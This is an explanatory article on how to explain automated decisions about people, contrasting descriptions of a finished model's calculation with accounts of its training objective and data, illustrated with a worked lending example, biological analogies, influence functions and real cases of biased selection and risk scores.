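# Explaining an automated decision by how the model was trained

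## Two kinds of answer to a person refused by a model

Lenders, employers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. The model turns facts about a person into a number, and the organisation acts on that number. The person it decides about is called the decision subject. If the decision goes against her, she may ask why, and the organisation can answer in two ways. It can describe what the finished model did with her data, including which facts it used and how much each one counted. It can also explain how the model came to treat those facts that way, by describing the task its builders set and the records they used. Both answers can be true of the same refusal. People disagree about which one a decision subject needs or has a right to, and the disagreement is easier to follow with a case small enough to work out by hand.

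### A lender with three past borrowers

In this invented example, a lender wants to predict how much an applicant will repay, in thousands, using only the number of years she has spent in her current job. Its model multiplies the years by a fixed number, the slope. To find a good slope, the lender looks at three past borrowers.

| Past borrower | Years in current job | Amount repaid (thousands) |
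|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 |

These records are the training data, and each borrower is one training example. The amount repaid is the label, the recorded outcome that the lender wants the model to predict. The slope is the model's only weight, a number inside the model that is set by training. A large neural network has billions of weights.

Training is the search for good weights, and for that the lender needs a measure of how bad a given slope is. It uses least squares. For each past borrower it takes the gap between the amount repaid and the amount predicted, squares the gap, and adds up the three results. With a slope of *w* the total is

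(1 − *w*)² + (2 − 2*w*)² + (0 − 3*w*)² = 14*w*² − 10*w* + 5.

This total is the objective, the quantity that training minimises. The choice of label is part of the objective too, because the lender would be minimising a different total if it had recorded, say, its profit on each loan. The total is a U-shaped curve when plotted against *w*, and its lowest point is where 28*w* − 10 = 0, so the slope *w* is 5/14, or about 0.357.

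The model does not fit the data well. It predicts 0.36, 0.71 and 1.07 for people who actually repaid 1, 2 and 0. No straight line through zero can match all three, and this one has the smallest total error.

A new applicant has spent two years in her job, so her score is 2 × 0.357, or 0.71. The lender approves people who score 1 or more, so it refuses her, although borrower B had also spent two years in the job and repaid 2.

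With one weight, the lender can solve for the bottom of the bowl directly. Builders of larger models usually cannot, so they use gradient descent, which starts from random weights and takes many small steps downhill. If the lender had used it, starting from a slope of 0 with steps of one hundredth of the curve's steepness, the slope would have passed through 0.1, 0.172 and 0.224 on the way to 0.357. Starting from 1, it would have come down through 0.82 and 0.69 to the same value. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. It makes no difference for this lender, because the bowl has one bottom. A neural network's objective generally has many low places, so two seeds can lead to different models.

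The slope is fixed once training stops. The model then has a disposition, which is a tendency to give certain outputs for certain inputs. This model adds 357 to the predicted repayment for every year in the job, and it puts everyone with less than 2.8 years below the cut-off.

### Four replies to one question

If the applicant asks why the lender turned her down, the shortest reply is the calculation. Her two years in the job, at 0.357 a year, give 0.71, and the lender requires 1. She can also see from this that 2.8 years would have been enough.

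The lender could instead tell the applicant the model's training objective. It trained the model to predict how much a borrower will repay, minimizing the total squared error, and it refuses people whose predicted repayment is low. She then knows that the score estimates repayment, and she can infer what it doesn't measure, such as whether the loan would benefit her.

The lender could instead describe its records as a whole. Among its past borrowers, those with more years in the job did not tend to repay more, and the one with the most years repaid nothing. That is why the model counts only 357 for each year the applicant has worked, although A and B each repaid 1,000 per year worked.

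An answer could also point to one past borrower. A and B would each give a slope of 1 if fitted alone, and C would give a slope of 0. The final slope is the average of these, weighted by the square of the years: 1 for A, 4 for B and 9 for C. C therefore has nine fourteenths of the total weight, and without C in the records the applicant would have got the loan.

All of these replies are correct, but they are of two kinds. The calculation is a mechanism-level explanation, which cites how the finished model got this output from this input. The others are design-level explanations, which cite the objective, training data or training process that gave the model its dispositions. The calculation uses the slope, 0.357, without explaining it. The design-level replies explain the slope but contain nothing about the applicant, whose two years enter only in the calculation. Anyone who offers the history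 of the slope as a reason for her refusal is therefore also relying on the calculation, at least tacitly.

### Mayr's warbler

Biologists have established terms for a similar pair of answers. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began to fly south on the night of 25 August. He gave four causes and called them equally legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain environmental signals, whereas the screech owl nesting next to it lacks that constitution and stays. The warbler's physiology is tied to day length, and the days had shortened past a certain point. A cold air mass also came through from the north on 25 August.

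Mayr called the effects of short days and cold air on the bird's physiology the proximate causes of its migration. The winter shortage of food and the bird's genetic disposition were the ultimate causes, which "have a history" and which natural selection built into the system over thousands of generations. Proximate causes answer "how?", and ultimate causes answer "why?" in the sense of "how come?". Mayr thought that biologists had wasted much effort by confusing the two. For example, earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb replied that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland will make its legs grow at any time, even when it is far too young to live on land. On Mayr's account, they were answering different questions. Similarly, a lender who repeats that the score was 0.71 doesn't answer an applicant who wants to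 know why a year counts for so little.

Mayr's distinction seems to fit trained models closely, partly because of his choice of words. He described the functional biologist as someone who studies how an organism decodes the program in its DNA, and the evolutionary biologist as someone who studies the history of such programs. An animal that acts on its genetic program, he wrote, is no more and no less purposive than a computer that responds to its inputs as programmed. Running a model corresponds roughly to decoding the program, and training it to the program's history. But Mayr put the warbler's genetic constitution among the ultimate causes, although the bird still carries it on the night it leaves. The lender's slope is likewise both a working part of the model and a result of its training.

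Speaking of the ultimate causes of a model's output goes beyond what Mayr claimed, and he might have resisted it. In an interview, he said that inanimate matter has only one set of causes while living organisms always have both, and he called this difference absolute. A trained model is inanimate, but a long process of adjustment has left it with dispositions.

"Ultimate" does not mean final or most important here. Nesse (2019), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, notes that Mayr later recommended "evolutionary" instead because of the word's associations. Lawyers also use "proximate cause" differently, for a cause connected closely enough with a harm for a court to hold someone liable for it. A court might call a lender's careless choice of training data a proximate cause, while a biologist extending Mayr's terms would call it an ultimate one.

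### Tinbergen's four questions, and their use for machines

Two years after Mayr's article, Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the scientific study of animal behaviour, drew finer distinctions by asking four questions about any behaviour. Verhulst and Bolhuis (2010) report that he took three of them (causation, survival value and evolution) from Julian Huxley and added the question of how the behaviour develops in the individual. Later writers mostly call the four questions mechanism, function, evolutionary history and development.

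Nesse illustrates Tinbergen's four questions with fever. Its mechanism is how the body detects the relevant cues and adjusts its temperature. Its development is how those mechanisms grow in an individual. Its function is the selective advantage of being able to run a fever, and its evolutionary history is the series of changes by which the responsible mechanisms arose. Nesse arranges the four in a two-by-two table, with mechanism and development on the proximate side and function and history on the evolutionary side. This tidy scheme is partly the work of later writers. Taborsky (2014) argues that the four questions have been influential for five decades partly because people misunderstood the purpose of Tinbergen's article.

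In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed a science that would observe algorithms in use much as ethologists observe animals. They kept all four of Tinbergen's questions. The table sets their version beside his and applies it to the invented lender.

| Question | Asked about an animal | Asked about a machine, after Rahwan and colleagues | Answer for the lender's model |
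|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What in the animal produces the behaviour? | How does a particular setting trigger and generate the behaviour? | 2 × 0.357 = 0.71, which is below 1 |
| Development | How does the individual acquire it? | Which design choices, training data and experience led to it? | Least squares on A, B and C gave a slope of 0.357 |
| Function | How does it affect survival and reproduction? | Whom does it serve, and does that make such machines more common? | The lender keeps the model as long as it pays |
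| Evolutionary history | Through what stages did it evolve? | What have earlier machines and human choices handed down? | The lender took over an older habit of scoring people by formula |

Their examples show how broad each heading is. Mechanism includes the way a poker program represents the state of the game, which may explain its play. Development includes the engineer's choice of architecture, learning rate and labelled dataset. It also includes the machine's own experience, as when a trading program trained to maximise long-term profit learns peculiar short-term strategies from the market's responses. Function covers why some machines spread. For example, a site that does not maximise its users' engagement may lose out to sites that do, whatever the effect on public debate. Evolutionary history covers loose inheritance, such as the early decisions about microprocessors that still constrain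 computing.

Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that machines evolve differently from animals. A change in one driverless car can reach millions of others through a software update, and algorithms "have a designer with an objective in the background". This last difference matters a good deal to a refused applicant, because someone chose the lender's objective and she can ask that person for reasons. Mayr insisted that natural selection has no purpose, so it makes no sense to ask what purpose it had in shaping the warbler.

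### Where training belongs

Design-level explanations do not correspond neatly to ultimate causes, so the biological vocabulary does not quite carry over. The difficulty comes from what training most resembles.

Rahwan and colleagues put training data under development. This seems natural, since a model starts out untrained and changes as it learns from examples. But biologists who follow Mayr count development as proximate. Nesse and Brown both classify it this way, Nesse in a table and Brown (2020) in *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo*. For Brown, the question of how a horse's limbs and hooves develop calls for a proximate answer, while the question of why the hoof has a single toe calls for an ultimate one. On this reading, the story of borrowers A, B and C is as proximate an explanation as the multiplication.

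Other authors liken training to selection. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent in very large networks as a process that selects and stabilises the "fittest" weights, and calls it conceptually analogous to evolutionary selection. The same discussion also relies on the overproduction and pruning of nerve connections in childhood, which is selection within one individual's development, so the comparison with evolution is less clear-cut than it sounds. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), a paper on networks whose units learn to be either excitatory or inhibitory, suggests, only as a conceptual analogy, that training may compress evolutionary selection, development and learning from experience into a single process.

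The lender's slope can be compared to either a learned trait or an inherited one. Gradient descent moves one weight in small steps, as in an individual that learns, and there is no population of rival slopes that breed or die out. From the applicant's side, though, the slope resembles the constitution a warbler inherits from earlier generations, because it was there before she applied, her case did not change it, and it is the same for everybody.

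The objective is even harder to classify. Rahwan and colleagues mention training for accuracy on labelled data under development, but discuss the aim of maximising engagement, and the commercial pressures behind it, under function. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which restates the four questions for researchers who study the insides of neural networks, puts such incentives under evolution. The three design-level replies to the applicant may therefore fall under different headings.

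Biologists also disagree about whether the original distinction is clean. Brown describes a challenge from researchers in evolutionary developmental biology, which studies the role of development in evolution. On the standard view, one can explain why horses have single-toed hooves by saying that ancestors with smaller side toes left more offspring, and ignore how an embryo builds a foot. These researchers reply that selection can only work on the variants that development supplies, so a full answer to the "why" question must include the developmental mechanisms that made the loss of toes possible. The lender's case is similar. Least squares on the three records gives 5/14 only because the lender restricted the model to a straight line through zero. A model that could fit a curve could have predicted 2 for people with two years in the job and 0 for people with three. The form of the finished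 model is part of its mechanism, and it also limited what training could produce.

Anyone can still distinguish the multiplication from how the slope got its value. We can use the terms "mechanism-level" and "design-level" for that difference without deciding whether training is more like selection or growing up.

### What the applicant should hear

There are four views on what the lender should give the applicant it refused. The first is that it should tell her the model's objective and describe the training data, because these determine what her score measures and why a year in the job counts for as much as it does. The second is that it should name the training examples that most affected her score, which here would mean telling her about C. The third, held by those who favour mechanism-level explanation, is that it would help her most to learn what the finished model did with her data,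 including what would have changed the result. The fourth is that no causal account of the calculation or the training is enough unless the lender can also justify refusing her on that basis.

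## The case for explaining a decision by the model's objective and training data

Suppose the lender gives its refused applicant only the calculation. She learns that each year in her job added 0.357 to her score, and she will probably think of a reason for that herself. She may think that people who stay in one job are steady, and that steady people repay their debts. The lender's staff might give her the same explanation in good faith, since it fits the positive slope.

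The three records behind the model suggest the opposite, since borrower C had the most years in the job and repaid nothing. If the lender had let its line start at any height instead of forcing it through zero, least squares would have given a slope of −0.5, so each extra year would have lowered the prediction. The applicant's score would then have been 1, enough for the loan. A line through zero could only slope upwards here, because nobody has a negative number of years in a job or repays less than nothing. The model appears to reward long service because the lender forced the line through zero, and nobody could discover that from the number 0.357.

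People who want to explain decisions by the objective and the training data think such mistakes are easy to make and hard to catch from the finished model. Much of their case comes from machine-learning researchers writing about how to study models scientifically. These researchers did not discuss what an organisation owes the people it refuses, so some of their reasons may not hold when an applicant asks for the explanation.

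### Just-so stories

Saphra (2023) argues that without knowing how a model developed during training, it is hard to tell a pleasing story about it from a useful analysis. Her article in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, applies that label to methods that examine only a model's final state. As a warning to people who interpret neural networks, she retells how Europeans believed for centuries that a cuckoo's egg honoured the bird whose nest it landed in, because the bird could show Christian hospitality by feeding the guest. They saw the feeding correctly but misunderstood the reason for it. Darwin's work on brood parasites in 1859 undermined their explanation, and the host came to be seen as the victim of a trick.

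In a typical story, an analyst finds a neuron (one of the small units that make up a network) that responds only to pictures of a certain class, and concludes that the network uses it to recognise that class. Saphra points out that the neuron may instead be a leftover, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training with no function. Leavitt and Morcos reported in 2021 that such neurons harm a network's performance, and Ranadive and colleagues explained in 2023 that they are leftovers from an early stage of training.

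Saphra nearly told a story of this kind herself. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers many times with different seeds, and the models fell into clusters that generalised differently. The team suspected that each run had become trapped in one of several separate low regions of the objective. But one cluster might have contained slower runs that would later have moved to the other. To check, they examined copies of the models saved at several points in training. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, which supported the team's suspicion. Some other models, however, crossed to the better cluster.

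She concedes that watching a model train does not prove what caused what, because "Causal claims require interventions". Biologists who study antibiotic resistance deliberately expose bacteria to antibiotics, and by the same standard a lender that blames borrower C for the low slope should remove C and train again. She also concedes that some claims need no history. Ancient people could tell that eyes see without knowing how eyes evolved, and anyone can check that 2 × 0.357 is 0.71. She proposes that researchers who analyse a finished model also run the same analysis on earlier copies.

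### Two ways to ask why

Saphra also co-wrote *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which makes a broader argument. The paper separates two questions that people tend to run together: why a model did X on input Y, and "why did the model develop this behavior?" It grants that the first question has some use, for example to companies concerned with product assurance, user satisfaction and compliance, but calls it "fundamentally limited" as science.

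Their main reason is that an account of the training process can cover every model the process produces, while an account of one finished model covers a single set of weights. They cite Tigges and colleagues, who followed mechanisms inside language models through training and across models of different sizes. The broad mechanisms stayed the same, but the particular neurons taking part kept changing. A statement about what one numbered neuron does may therefore not hold for another copy of the model. They complain that most research on the inner workings of networks neglects the "ultimate cause" (a term Mayr also used) of the structures it finds.

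They also think people who skip the second question repair models badly. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model was still biased. The "post" in their title refers to post-production, when film-makers correct problems from the shoot.

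Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that the science they want barely exists yet. Developers can predict fairly well how low a large model's training error will fall from its size and the computing power used to train it, but they can't predict bias this way. For example, if an image generator's training pictures show women in each profession as often as women actually work in it, the pictures it generates still won't match those proportions. Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that would make them match. Researchers have shown that models are biased and that training data are unbalanced, but few studies connect the two quantitatively. An organisation that tells someone "our data made the model treat you this way" may therefore be right about the direction of the effect without knowing its size.

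### A recipe shorter than the result

A trained network is also much harder to describe than the procedure that made it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. Engineers can inspect every weight, but Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to grasp how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

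Lillicrap and Kording argue that, at least so far, people have needed a compact description of a system to understand it meaningfully. Three rules are enough to make a player of noughts and crosses unbeatable. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go, although people have long tried to write instruction books for the game. Researchers who tried to shrink networks that classify everyday photographs could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people cannot make sense of the smaller networks either. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the world the networks learn from, which is full of details that don't follow from any simple rule. For instance, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them.

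The recipe for training fits on a few pages. It consists of the architecture (the arrangement of the network's units), the objective, the rule for adjusting the weights and the method of optimisation. Lillicrap and Kording leave the training data off this list. They say that someone could read out the contents of every image and its label, and the listener would still not understand the whole. The same would hold for a bank with three million past borrowers. It can state its objective in a sentence, but any summary of its records will leave out most of what gave the weights their values.

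Lillicrap and Kording allow that researchers may one day find a compact language for trained networks. Their argument also depends on the size of the model. The invented lender's model has one weight, and describing the multiplication takes fewer words than explaining how the weight arose, so the argument supports design-level explanation for a large network but hardly supports it for a short scorecard. The argument is also harder to apply to decisions about people. Lillicrap and Kording say that finished weights are of little use except for the exact task they already perform, while the recipe helps anyone who wants to change the system. An engineer may well want to change it, but the applicant is asking about the exact task, because that is where the model turned her down.

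Generality is also less useful to a refused applicant than to a scientist. She has one refusal to understand, and Biderman and colleagues assign questions about single outputs to compliance, which roughly means answering people like her. Generality begins to matter to her if she suspects that the lender's model disadvantages everyone of her age or sex, because she is then asking how the model generally behaves. The warning about just-so stories applies best to her case. Once an applicant, her lawyer and the lender's staff know a rule, they will all try to guess the reason behind it, and a wrong guess may lead them to accept a bad model or condemn a good one.

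### Asking the people who built it

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) examine how people guess at the reasons behind a model's rules in credit, employment and the law. They call a model inscrutable if nobody can follow its rules even with full access, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't see why they should hold. Explaining the model's mechanism addresses inscrutability. When a model is nonintuitive, people rely on intuition to make sense of its rules, often without noticing.

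Intuition sometimes works well for judging what a model has learned. A model trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The association held in the records because patients with asthma watched their breathing, came to hospital sooner and got faster treatment. Anyone with a little medical knowledge could see that it was a dangerous guide to who needs care. But Selbst and Barocas note that if the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, an expert would not have known how to interpret the link.

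People can also find an intuitive reason for almost anything. In another well-known case, researchers found that a model built to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background of the photographs. Most people immediately explain this by saying that wolves live in snowy places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had the snow and had to look it up. They concluded that the story would have been just as compelling if the huskies had been the ones in the snow.

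They would therefore ask the developers directly, "Why are these the rules?" The developers should have to record their choices and reasons, which aren't visible in the model's weights. In credit scoring, a lender may want to avoid defaults, maximize profit, or reach people whom other lenders overlook. The first aim suggests a model that predicts the likelihood of default, and the second a model that predicts profit per applicant. A lender with the third aim may also predict default, but look for other kinds of data. The record should also cover how the score is used, which the weights don't show either. For example, one creditor might reject everyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 50 per cent, while a credit union might send everyone between 40 and 60 per cent to a loan officer.

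Selbst and Barocas imagine a lawsuit to show what a record of a model's design would add. A lender's model uses data from social media, its predictions are reliable, and it turns down Black applicants disproportionately often. Some of them sue. The lead engineer, asked in court why social media should bear on credit, can only answer that the data show it does. With a record of the design, she might be able to show that her team had tested the model with and without these data, and that including them reduced the racial disparity. Or the record might show that more obvious kinds of information would have worked equally well but were very expensive to collect. Selbst and Barocas argue that a court should hear such reasons, which no description of the finished model contains. They don't claim that either reason should win the case, and they find cost the harder one to judge.

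They write that pointing to patterns in the training data "cannot be a sufficient explanation" for a decision. A lender that replied "our past borrowers taught the model this" would also have to defend its choice of borrowers and of the outcome it recorded. They expect that some models will be impossible to judge even with full documentation, and they call documentation a necessary complement to explaining a model's internals.

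The proposal also serves the applicant less directly than it may seem, because the record is intended for regulators, courts and sometimes the public. A company could keep its record private until a dispute arose, so the applicant might have to sue before she saw it. European data protection law already lets firms keep the assessments it requires for high-risk processing private in the same way.

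### St George's Hospital Medical School

Three real cases show what design-level explanation can add, and for whom. In the oldest, a London medical school used a computer program to choose which applicants to interview. A member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote it to save work and make selection more consistent. According to *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, British Medical Journal, 1988), he analysed how the school's selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with their gradings. He did by hand roughly what gradient descent does automatically, with the selectors' gradings as the labels. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

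The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and people from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of the roughly 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

Two senior lecturers at the school, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, exposed this in December 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls confronting Franglen, who went pale and replied, "It used to be worse". The next day Collier and Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced race discrimination law.

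A mechanism-level explanation would have told a rejected woman with a non-European name that her sex, surname and birthplace had lowered her score. That would have been enough for her to complain, even if she knew nothing about the program's origin. Reading the program's rules would have been enough to reveal the problem, but many staff had never learned what it contained, and those who did know failed to report it.

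The program's origin also showed that it had copied its treatment of her from people. Lowry and Macpherson stress that it introduced no new bias and merely reflected what was already in the system. The correlation only partly supports this, since two sets of grades can agree at 90 to 95 per cent and still differ on a fair number of candidates. But if Lowry and Macpherson are broadly right, switching the program off would have sent later applicants back to the selectors it imitated. The Commission's recommendations accordingly dealt with people as well as software. It wanted schools to train their selectors to recognise discrimination and to give no one sole charge of any stage. It also wanted the national form to ask about racial origin, so that schools could compare the people they accepted with those who applied.

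The program's origin also cast doubt on schools that had no part in it. At St George's, 12 per cent of students had non-European names, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, and Lowry and Macpherson found this comparison more worrying than reassuring. St George's had at least recorded its habits in a form that Burke and Collier could inspect. The school accepted the findings and changed its admissions procedures, as a minister told MPs in a written answer in February 1988 (UK Parliament, *St George's Medical School*). Only the school could make that change, and it also offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

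### A health score that predicted spending

A risk score used across the United States had rules that looked reasonable, unlike those of the St George's program, which were discriminatory on their face. Its fault lay in the label it was trained to predict. Health systems use the score to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the score at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

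The researchers compared patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. This happened because the developers had trained the model to predict the cost of a patient's care. Cost is easy to measure and usually rises with illness, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because access to care is unequal. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more active chronic illnesses than White patients, but their care cost only 12 per cent more.

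A Black patient who fell just short of the automatic cut-off would have learned from a mechanism-level explanation which of last year's insurance claims went into her score and how close she came. All of this would have been accurate. If the explanation had covered what would have changed the result, she might also have learned that larger medical bills would have got her in. That odd advice could have made an alert reader suspicious, but it would not have revealed that the model ranked her below White patients who were less ill.

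The design-level explanation reveals this if it contains more than the objective. A leaflet stating that the score predicts the cost of care would have been true but would probably have troubled nobody. Obermeyer and colleagues recognised the problem because they could also link the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and spending, broken down by race. They write that researchers without access to a model's training data and objective "can only guess" at how such disparities arise.

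"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimates that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This is a projection rather than a result observed at a hospital that had switched to a better label, but it shows how much can depend on one early decision about what to predict.

The patient could do very little about that decision. The developer could choose another label, and the hospital could demand one or stop using the score. Her doctor could use the information sooner than either of them. The doctor would still have considered a patient just below the automatic cut-off and, knowing that the score predicted spending, could have given more weight to how ill she was.

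### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's case is the most famous of the three and the least certain. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them on résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. The tool gave each candidate between one and five stars. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool did not rate candidates for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured résumés with verbs that male engineers tended to use, such as "executed" and "captured".

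No applicant is known to have been rejected because of the tool. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, though the company did not dispute that they looked at its recommendations. If the tool did lead to a woman's rejection, she could have learned from a mechanism-level explanation that mentioning her chess club had lowered her rating. Like the applicant to St George's, she would then have had strong evidence of discrimination. She could also have deleted the phrase and applied again.

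Amazon's engineers tried something similar when they edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but according to Dastin's sources, the models might still have sorted candidates in other discriminatory ways. The training data explain why. The models recognised some 50,000 terms, and if men and women write differently about themselves, many other words can stand in for a neutralised one. An engineer who knew where the penalties came from, and not only which words were penalised, had reason to doubt that neutralising more words would ever be enough.

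The usual account of their origin is still incomplete, because a mostly male set of résumés does not by itself make a model favor men. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that a tool which looks for résumés similar to those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Goodman may well be right about Amazon's tool, but the result depends on the objective as well as the data. If the label had been whether Amazon hired the person, and Amazon had hired equal shares of its male and female applicants, the word "women's" need not have counted against anybody. Dastin does not report what outcome the models were trained to predict. He also does not mention anyone retraining them on a different set of résumés, the kind of intervention Saphra asks for.

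Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random. Only the company could have corrected the training. Goodman and other critics told Reuters that a candidate would find it very hard to sue an employer over a tool like this, because she might never learn that the employer had used one.

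## The case for naming the training examples behind a decision

On the second view, the causes of a decision are individual training records. A record is a cause if the person would have got a different result had that record been missing or different. For the lender's applicant, that record is C's.

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) made the best-known case for explaining a prediction by its training examples. They noted that most earlier work explained predictions in terms of the finished model, for example by altering the input and watching the output, and did not explain where the model came from. They proposed tracing each prediction back through training to the examples "most responsible" for it. They mention people affected by decisions as an audience for explanations, although their demonstrations are mostly useful to developers.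 The approach has since become a regular part of the field. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) covers attribution to training samples alongside attribution to input features and model weights.

The main attraction of naming the training examples is that the explanation can be specific to each applicant. A lender that describes its objective and its records as a whole gives every refused applicant the same description, whereas the influential examples can differ from one person to the next. In the invented lender's model, C is the most influential borrower for everybody because every score is a multiple of the same slope. In a model with more weights, quite different past borrowers may have influenced the scores of a nurse of 25 and a builder of 60.

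People also already accept a similar kind of explanation from courts. A judge who rules against someone can point to an earlier case and explain why this one should go the same way.

### Training again without one borrower

The direct way to find out what a record contributed is to delete it, retrain the model from scratch and compare the two outputs. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. This is easy for the lender, because the best slope is the sum of each borrower's years times repayment, divided by the sum of the squared years. With all three borrowers, the slope is 5/14.

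Without C, the slope is 5/5 = 1 and the applicant scores 2.0. Without B, it is 1/10 and she scores 0.2. Without A, it is 4/13 and she scores 0.62. Only removing C gets her past the cut-off of 1. The records of A and B raised her score, so removing either would have left her further from a loan.

Instead of removing C, the lender could keep C and change the label. If C had repaid 667 instead of nothing, the slope would have been 0.5, and the applicant would have scored exactly 1 and got the loan. So the lender can tell her that C's presence in the records made the difference, or that C's failure to repay even 667 did. Both statements are true, but they assume different changes to the records, so influence always means the change in an output that would follow from a stated change to a training example.

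The drawback of leave-one-out retraining is the amount of computation it requires. A bank with three million past borrowers would have to train its model three million times to find out how much each borrower's record mattered.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

The influence function is a shortcut for estimating how a model would change if one training record were removed. Statisticians had it long before anyone trained large networks, and *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites work on it by Hampel from 1974. Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning. To use it, one changes the record's weight very slightly, calculates how fast the model starts to change, and assumes that rate would hold until the record was gone.

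Suppose the lender counts borrower *i* slightly more than once, by adding a small extra amount *ε* of that borrower's squared error to the total. It then minimises

14*w*² − 10*w* + 5 + *ε*(*yᵢ* − *w xᵢ*)²,

where *xᵢ* is the borrower's years in the job and *yᵢ* the amount repaid. At the bottom of this new curve the steepness is zero:

28*w* − 10 − 2*ε xᵢ*(*yᵢ* − *w xᵢ*) = 0.

With *ε* at zero, this gives the old slope of 5/14. If *ε* is tiny, the slope moves by a tiny amount Δ, and 28*w* − 10 grows from zero to 28Δ. The gap between what the borrower repaid and what the model predicted, *yᵢ* − *w xᵢ*, hardly changes, so we can use its old value and call it *rᵢ*, the residual. Then 28Δ = 2*ε xᵢ rᵢ*, and Δ = *ε xᵢ rᵢ*/14. Removing the borrower altogether means setting *ε* to −1, which gives the estimate

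change in slope ≈ −*xᵢ rᵢ*/14.

For a model with many weights, Koh and Liang write the same result as −*H*⁻¹∇*L*. ∇*L* is the gradient of the example's error, which measures how hard the example pulls on each weight and in which direction. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the objective curves, and so how strongly the training examples together resist changes to the weights. In the lender's case, *H* is 28. For a network with millions of weights, *H* is too large to invert directly, so Koh and Liang approximate the part of the calculation that uses its inverse.

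The last step is to multiply the change in the slope by the applicant's two years, which gives the change in her score. The table compares the estimates with the results when the lender retrains the model.

| Borrower removed | Years × residual | Estimated score | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 0.64 = 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| B | 2 × 1.29 = 2.57 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| C | 3 × −1.07 = −3.21 | 1.17 | 2.00 |

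The estimates put the three borrowers in the right order and correctly show that she would have got the loan without C. But they greatly underestimate C's effect. The influence function predicts that her score would have risen by 0.46 without C, when it would have risen by 1.29.

The error comes from C's large weight in the fit. The model predicts that C will repay 1.07, which gives a residual of −1.07, but that prediction is low because C itself pulled the line down. A line fitted to A and B alone would predict 3 for C, giving a residual of −3. Using −3 in the formula instead of −1.07 gives exactly the right answer. The formula therefore underestimates the effect of a record that dominates the fit. A has only a fourteenth of the total weight and barely moves the line, so the estimate for A is almost perfect.

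Statisticians can correct for this by dividing each estimate by one minus the example's share of the weight. For C, the divisor is 5/14, which makes the estimate 2.8 times as large and brings the predicted score to 2.0. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), a method for much larger models, starts from a similar correction for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. At a bank with millions of borrowers, one person would rarely have enough weight for the correction to matter.

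The estimate can also get the decision wrong. If the lender halved C's weight instead of removing C, the applicant would score 1.05 and get the loan, but the influence function predicts a score of 0.94 and a refusal. The estimate is very accurate for small changes, and Li and colleagues confirmed in experiments on pictures of clothing that its rankings get worse as the change to an example's weight gets larger. Koh and Liang acknowledged this limit and left open how to estimate the effect of a whole group of records, such as all the patients from one hospital. The derivation also assumes that the objective has a single lowest point and that training reached it. This is seldom true of a neural network, so the accuracy of the estimates there has to be tested by experiment.

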